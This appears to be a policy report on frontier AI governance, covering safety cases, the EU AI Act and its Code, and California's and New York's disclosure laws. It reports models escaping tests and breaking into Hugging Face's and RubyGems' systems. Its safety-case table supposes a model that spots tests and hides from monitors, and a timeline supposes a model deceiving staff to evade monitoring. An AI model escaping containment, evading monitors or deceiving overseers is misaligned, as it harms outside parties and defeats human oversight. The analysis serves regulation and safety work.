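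Formal assessments did not yet fully cover the risks of models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on its legal duties, covered externally deployed models but included internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they would get around human oversight. Internal use can begin well before release. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it.

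In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concluded that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It stressed that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, rather than impose requirements on them. The paper's diagnosis fits the events of 2026, including AISI's own accident, but standards developed this way will take time to write, and companies may not follow them.

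### How a safety case works

A review between stages is only as good as the evidence and reasoning it is based on, and a safety case is meant to organise both. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from aviation to healthcare later adopted them. A safety case for the pharmacy chatbot from the first section would have the following parts.

The **claim** is that the chatbot gives customers at most one dangerous answer a month. The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument is that the chatbot rarely makes a dangerous mistake and a pharmacist catches nearly all of those it makes. The **evidence** is the 6,000 clean tests and a trial that measured how many errors pharmacists catch. The case also depends on **assumptions**, for example that customers ask questions like those in the tests and that pharmacists stay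 alert. **Defeaters** are facts that would make the case fail, such as the supplier changing the underlying model. If staff list the defeaters in advance, they know when the chief pharmacist's approval no longer applies.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims and then into the evidence for them, so a reader can see which claims lack support. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which helped bring the method to AI, urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

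In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer wants 500 engineers to use an unreleased model for coding for a month. Its safety case for this internal deployment might claim that the chance of an unauthorised action harming anyone outside the company is at most 1%.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely attempts a harmful unauthorised action | It will behave in new tasks as it did in old ones | No attempts in 60,000 replayed tasks | It can't tell a replay from real work | Its reasoning mentions being tested |
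| Access limits block 99% of attempts | Each task has only the permissions it needs | Repeated attacks by expert testers and other models | Nobody weakens the settings | Testers find a new way out |
| Monitoring stops 90% of the rest in time | An alert halts the task automatically | Drills with planted bad behaviour | The model's reasoning remains readable | Detection rates fall in later drills |

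At 20 tasks a day for 20 working days, the engineers would give the model 200,000 tasks. By the rule of three, 60,000 clean replays put the rate of harmful attempts below 1 in 20,000, which still allows ten attempts in the month. The expected number that get past both the access limits and the monitoring is

$$10\times0.01\times0.1=0.01$$

or a chance of about 1%. The case just meets its criterion, with no safety margin.

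The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a model that can defeat the access limits is also good at hiding from the monitor, monitoring might stop only half of the remaining attempts, and the chance of harm rises to about 5%. If the model recognises 90% of the replays and behaves well in them, only 6,000 tests are informative, and the chance of harm rises to about 10% even if monitoring works as planned.

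The criterion also needs examining, because a 1% risk each month amounts to about 11% over a year, which other internet users might reasonably find too high. A cautious developer would start with 50 engineers and expand only if the evidence held up. Approval would end after a month, or sooner if staff found a reason to doubt the safety case or replaced the model with a later version.

### What safety engineers object to

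*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticizes AI researchers for using the term "safety case" without most of the method. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases are instead written after a model exists, to try to justify deploying it.

They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because its builders made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step in showing that it is safe. A developer who finishes a model, finds no serious problem in tests and declares it safe has left out most of the argument for its safety. The result can be "paper safety", a document that gives formal approval to a decision already made.

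Some published AI safety cases also have technical gaps. One presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Low scores on hacking tests, for instance, would support such a claim only if the case also showed that the tests covered the relevant attacks and that the model performed as well as it could.

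Some researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. The criticism implies that this record gives them little support if they leave out the methods behind it.

OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by requiring a safety case before training continues. AISI had also included training in its 2024 definition of a safety case. But Feakins and colleagues object to writing separate cases for separate stages, and reviews between stages could easily lead to that. A training choice might make a model's reasoning less readable, as happened with Astra, and so weaken the monitoring that staff rely on months later. A reviewer who looks only at internal deployment would learn of the weakness when it was hard to fix.

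The comparison with aircraft has limits, because engineers choose an engine's parts and can usually explain what each one does, while AI developers discover much of a model's behaviour after training it. The case that a model is safe therefore has to rely more on tests. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This difficulty is a reason to make weaker claims and allow larger safety margins.

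Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases distort judgment and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply is fair, but whoever writes a case usually wants it to succeed. The dissenting report is therefore one of the more valuable parts of OpenAI's guidelines, if its writer is free to be blunt.

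### Quick correction, or a judge in its own case?

OpenAI corrected several weaknesses much faster than a legislature could have. It stopped the riskiest work immediately, announced broader changes six weeks after its security response began, and within 20 weeks had described reviews between stages. By comparison, Congress took three years to strengthen the FDA's powers after Merck withdrew Vioxx. OpenAI also accepted expensive delays, published an account of the incident, and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produce independent reports. In September, its monitoring detected in minutes the kind of activity the company had missed in July.

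But the September failure also casts doubt on OpenAI's judgment about when to resume. In August it had started installing controls meant to stop any single compromised component from opening a path to the internet. A month later, a faulty setting was enough to give a model limited internet access. An outside inspector might have missed the setting too, but OpenAI alone decided that its defences were good enough to continue.

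Other companies made similar judgments for themselves. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Anthropic had reported escapes in its own tests.

Some former OpenAI employees doubt that its internal checks are strong enough. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 of its launches before he resigned, wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush between launches left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

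*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI dismissed the three of them. Wang had helped lead the safety case programme, and the other two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They argue that the dismissals made colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, but dissenting reports and vetoes are of little use if people are afraid to use them.

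The quick changes are good evidence that OpenAI can repair its defences, but they don't show that it should decide how much risk other people bear. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the July tests, and the executives who can veto a run work for a company that loses time and money when they veto one. British nuclear operators can shut down a reactor themselves but need the regulator's consent to restart it after a periodic shutdown. AI companies could follow a similar rule after any incident that harms outsiders, stopping work themselves but resuming only when an independent body agrees. If that body had needed a week to decide in October, OpenAI's pause would have lasted less than three weeks.

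## The EU AI Act: a law revised while the technology moved

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order safeguards and have a model taken off the European market. These powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, more than five years before enforcement began. Legislators had to redesign the law in the meantime.

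### Sixty-four months

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by its use. It would have imposed strict duties on software for screening job applicants and none on a spam filter. It had no rules for a model that could do both jobs and thousands of others.

Critics noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned about it in August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI that November, and France took up the idea in 2022. By late 2022, as ChatGPT was becoming famous, the member states had agreed on some duties. The European Parliament proposed a fuller scheme in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version in December.

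| Date | Months since proposal | The law | AI models |
|---|---:|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| November 2022 | 19 | Member states are close to a common position | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | 32 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | GPT-4 is nine months old |
| August 2024 | 40 | Act enters into force | OpenAI previews o1, a reasoning model, a month later |
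| July 2025 | 51 | Commission publishes the Code of Practice | o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are on the market |
| August 2025 | 52 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | 64 | Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Fable 5 is two months old; GPT-6 Astra follows in September |

Over those 64 months, the length of the tasks the best models can complete would have grown roughly 500-fold, even at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025.

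Legislators agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release, but another 32 months passed before anyone could enforce them. For the last 12 of those months, the duties applied, but the Commission had no power to punish breaches. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems near the end of that period. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

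### Two routes to the market

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk because of what they are for. The first is stand-alone systems in eight listed areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. The second is AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) noted that all three drafts of the law relied on self-assessment. Under the Act, most providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own systems, then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside body's approval, and AI inside a product goes through the product's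 usual assessment. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment.

The second route applies to the general-purpose models that AI products are built on. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The developer does not need permission to release it.

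Suppose a software company builds a tool on top of a large model to rank job applicants. The company has to show that the tool treats applicants properly, and the model's developer has to consider whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code |
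| When | Before sale and after a substantial change | Throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before sale |
| What is acceptable | Residual risk that the provider judges acceptable | Criteria that the developer sets and justifies |
| Months from proposal to enforceable duties | 80 for stand-alone systems, 88 for those in products | 64 |

### What developers promise under the Code

The Act describes the systemic-risk duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the law, and the others must show compliance another way. Independent experts drafted the safety and security chapter over nine months, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the whole Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

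Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer writes a general framework and then takes each model through much the same steps as the pharmacy's chatbot went through. It first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also search for other risks, using incident reports and what it knows about similar models, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm. Most company frameworks contained almost no such commitment.

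To analyse a risk, the developer collects outside evidence, tests the model and works out how the harm could unfold. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody predicted. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code accepts either a probability or a word such as "moderate". Independent evaluators normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

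The developer then sets acceptance criteria. For each risk, it normally defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It must explain why staying within these criteria keeps each risk and the model's overall risk acceptable. But the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster, and a developer can comply with tiers defined by capability alone.

The criteria must also include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its ability, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a developer's next tier starts at 60 points on a test of laboratory skills, and its model scores 45. Users of past models found ways to add about 10 points, and updates planned for the next six months should add 8. The developer should treat the score as 63 and prepare the safeguards for the next tier now. This is the margin that Anthropic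 dropped from its own policy in 2024, except that it does not depend on predicting how ability grows with computing power.

The developer may then proceed with developing, using or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Staged release is one of the safeguards the Code suggests.

Finally, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation fail, much like the defeaters in a safety case. It includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, which makes it harder for the developer to show the regulator only flattering examples. The developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable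 models, with some exceptions, and before releasing a significant change. The public may see only a summary.

The AI Office gets the developer's safety report by the day of release. If it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. So a model can reach millions of people before any official has read the full report. The FDA has months to study a drug before anyone may sell it.

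The deadlines for reporting incidents are tighter. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The heavier duties depend on which models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of this number is

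$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a leading model in early 2025, a model crosses the line at about 110 billion parameters. GPT-3 used roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 30 times too few.

Training compute was a reasonable measure for regulators to use in 2023. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that a model's general performance had risen fairly predictably with the computing power and data used to train it, so regulators could roughly anticipate what the next model would do. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators could track and only a few rich companies could afford. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can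 measure a dangerous ability only once the model exists.

Reasoning models weakened the link because they work through a problem at length before answering, so they can gain ability during use as well as during training. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens used about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in training, which is below the threshold. Generating each token takes roughly $2N$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it therefore uses about 100 times as much computing power as it would to answer directly, and none of that counts toward the threshold. Under the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes), fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data also count, so the extra training that teaches a model to reason is included. Caputo thought that counting the reasoning itself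 would stretch the Act's wording quite far.

The threshold also covers too many models. In July 2025 it covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). But the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter intended the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> would exempt many ordinary models, but would also make it easier to miss a small model that reasons well.

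The number is only a presumption, and the Commission can adjust it without a new law. It can change the threshold or add other measures through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists some of the criteria, including test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the model's reach in the EU market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model meets the threshold, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

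The Code deals with reasoning more directly by requiring developers to consider how much computing power will be available when people use a model. A large increase is a reason to redo the assessment. This requirement helps only with models already covered, so designation matters most for small, capable ones. The Commission could decide whose models to examine first by using a developer's total spending on AI research, the measure Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

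### The Digital Omnibus

Companies needed technical standards to know what high-risk duties such as "high-quality data" or "human oversight" meant in practice, but the standards were late. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) cites this delay and the cost of compliance as reasons for the Digital Omnibus, an amending law the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025.

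Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as the first substantive change to the Act. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months, and AI inside products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

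The delay may have lasting effects because the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if someone significantly changes their design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, although a company that keeps updating its product will probably lose that exemption.

The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that, since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. This rule could start within five months, while the high-risk duties were delayed, partly because recognising the harm required no new technical standard.

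The amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 40 months for the original Act. Legislators had a hard deadline and a narrower subject. The speed let them postpone some protections as well as add new ones.

### Does the Act reach the laboratory?

The Commission's first enforcement effort concerns models in testing. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the request as an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

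No formal case had begun by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. A breach could cost a company up to 3% of its annual sales, or €600 million on sales of €20 billion.

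The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research. The Act's recitals exclude "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" because it relies on concepts such as placing something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

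The Commission replies that the duties apply from a model's main training run until its retirement. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had already reported this position a year before the 2026 incidents. It makes practical sense, because the Code would achieve little if a developer could ignore risks until release.

Internal use may bring a model under the Act too. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four arguments for this from the article on the Act's scope and tests them against the exemptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. One of the Act's recitals supports both papers, because it exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's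 rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next product might well fail that test.

The Commission's reading is convincing for a model that the developer later sells, but weaker for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but only if that use is in the EU, and OpenAI is an American company.

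*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. This limit could be another argument against exempting a model that escapes from a closed test into the real world, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and the developer did not plan one.

The Commission may have an easier case if it focuses on the models these companies do sell in Europe. Under the Code, a serious incident with a similar model is a reason to reassess the risks of a model already on the market. Officials could ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic reassessed those risks promptly and whether their frameworks were adequate. That would avoid the hardest legal question, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect a dangerous test before it starts.

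Failures to report incidents should also be easier to prove than failures of containment. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the law required that report but may not require one for future incidents.

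Even a successful case might not prevent the next accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company ordered to withdraw a model could say it had already switched to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Such safeguards would be more useful than a sales ban, because nobody was selling the model.

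### Late, or able to adapt?

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht treats the Act as a warning, arguing that legislators twice wrote rules for the technology of the day shortly before it changed. The first draft regulated finished applications just before general-purpose models became the main concern. Legislators then added a training-compute threshold and pre-release duties, shortly before developers began to get large gains from reasoning at run time and to release models in frequent small steps. Leicht concludes that governments don't yet know enough for comprehensive regulation and should start with measures that suit any kind of AI, such as reporting rules, whistleblower protection and outside tests.

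Uuk draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Legislators saw the gap, rewrote the bill and created an office that can keep the rules current. The Code lets them change what they expect of developers without reopening the law. Uuk helped to shape these provisions, so he has a reason to think well of them, but work on general-purpose AI did begin a year before ChatGPT, which supports an important part of his account.

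Some parts of the Act held up better than others. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks needed no amendment when reasoning models arrived, and the Code covered run-time computing within ten months of o1's preview. The training threshold went out of date much sooner. The high-risk duties stalled because they depended on unfinished standards. The concept of placing a product on the market fits badly with a model that can do harm before anyone sells it. Rules tied to one way of building or selling AI held up worst, which supports Leicht's preference for rules that don't depend on the technology. But such rules can require more than transparency, as the systemic-risk duties do.

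Broad duties also have drawbacks. They leave developers to decide what "acceptable" means, at least until the Commission challenges their interpretation, and they are harder to plan for. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for constant experimentation, which makes its rules less stable. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested a review about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would have to do much of the updating through guidance.

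That office may be too small. It had more than 125 staff in July 2026, while the chairs had called for 100 in its AI safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act overall. They also complained that watching developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". They pointed to Britain's AISI, which pays well above normal government salaries and recruits experts from AI companies, though it has no rules to enforce.

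The Act's worst delay was in enforcement, and neither a better threshold nor a more flexible code would have shortened it. The Act still does not clearly apply to dangerous tests of unreleased models, but legislators can correct that gap faster. If the Commission proposed an amendment in January 2027 and legislators worked at the pace of the Omnibus, it could take effect that September. Companies would probably resist it more than they resisted a postponement of their duties, but the ban on nudification apps shows that a fast amendment can also add a restriction.

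## California and New York: disclosure without prior approval

California's legislators introduced Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, AI time horizons would have grown a little more than threefold in those 12 months, compared with about 500-fold over the EU's 64 months. SB 53 was quick to write partly because it requires developers to publish their own safety rules and report on their own models. No official has to approve a model before its release. New York has since passed a similar law.

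### From a veto to "trust but verify"

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required more. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), developers of the most powerful models would have had to test them, undergo an outside audit every year and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both chambers of the state legislature passed it in 2024, although eight of California's members of Congress had opposed it.

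Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Critics had also objected to the shutdown requirement, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies.

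Newsom had a good point about size, as OpenAI's small but capable o1-mini showed the same month. But SB 53 also relies on training compute, so this objection doesn't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The larger difference is that SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called in his veto message for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to lead the work, and their team published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report argued that legislators need not wait for harm, because simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries also count as evidence.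 It also argued that the science of testing AI was immature and companies disclosed little, so governments should first make companies produce more evidence.

The report called its approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design and publish their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports help others check what the companies are doing. The report took no position on any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, used it in July 2025 to expand SB 53 into a transparency law.

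### Whom SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cross California's threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

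Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, avoid misleading statements and publish basic facts at release, such as the model's intended uses. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere.

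### One release under SB 53

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

Take an invented developer with revenue of $2 billion:

| Date | Event | Duty under SB 53 | Who learns of it |
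|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Staff start using a new frontier model for most of their coding | Include any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use in the next summary to the state, normally every three months | State officials |
| 1 May | An outside group tests the model | None, because access for evaluation isn't deployment | Nobody yet |
| 1 June | The developer releases the model | Publish a report by the same day, with summaries of the risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them | The public |
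| 10 July | Staff discover that the model has deceived them to evade monitoring during ordinary work, materially increasing catastrophic risk | Report the incident by 25 July | State officials |
| 1 August | The developer loosens its framework | Publish the new version and a justification by 31 August | The public |

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies that already publish a system card can use it as the release report, so the law requires little new paperwork from them.

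Suppose the tests in May put the yearly chance of a disaster at 5%. The developer could release the model on 1 June if its own framework allowed that much risk. It would have to summarise the result honestly, although it could redact details to protect trade secrets or security. People harmed later might sue under general law, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the release.

The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a safety employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed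 them anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow definition to late amendments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules during the same period, made assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

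Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which also applies when a developer breaks its own framework. Making a voluntary promise legally binding is a real gain, but it also gives a company a reason to promise less, or to write "may consider" where it might have written "will". The $1 million penalty is also small compared with the money at stake. In the worked example for the 2023 proposal, a developer would be $300 million better off by skipping an assessment worth $10 billion to society. The penalty would hardly change that decision, though bad publicity or the threat of lawsuits might.

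### New York removes its release ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its strongest provision, described in Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, but the state could have challenged that judgment in court.

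That provision never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a "chapter amendment", a New York practice in which a governor signs a bill after legislators agree to change it. She signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word in many places. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

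New York's version is stricter than California's in a few respects. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew the registration every two years and pay the office's costs. The office can also write rules that require further reporting. Registration is not a licence, since the office can't refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. Unlike SB 53, the act has no special protection for whistleblowers.

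| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The same |
| When | Before release, with regular summaries on internal use | The same |
| What is acceptable | Whatever the developer's framework allows | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
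| Months from introduction to duties | 12 | About 22 |

### Attempts to override the states

Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in mid-2025, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Moses, its targets include California's laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to win in court. The Senate draft of September 2026 would override state AI laws, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

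SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents under a federal scheme that is at least as strict. Newsom admitted that the bill "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns against copying it nationally because it has no systematic way to check that companies comply. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

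### The first year

SB 53 was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

California's law counts stolen model weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count even if it causes no harm, unless it occurs during an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour. Late amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Wiener now says choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 was a mistake.

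OpenAI, a Californian company, told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but California's law did not require it to report the incident. New York copied California's definition, so its 72-hour deadline probably wouldn't have applied either. Near misses are some of the most useful evidence a government can collect, because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. Both states should require a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whatever the damage.

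*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on 10 November, finds that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

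The Carnegie study concludes that California needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies decisions that will affect how well the law works, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. These conclusions seem right, though the study wasn't written entirely by outsiders. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its authors, also co-led the 2025 expert report and has since joined Anthropic, and another author now works for the Office of Emergency Services. The office's annual reports, with anonymised information on incidents, begin in 2027.

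### What a company files

OpenAI, for example, uses its Frontier Governance Framework both to comply with SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. This helps Californians because the document covers manipulation and safety margins, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

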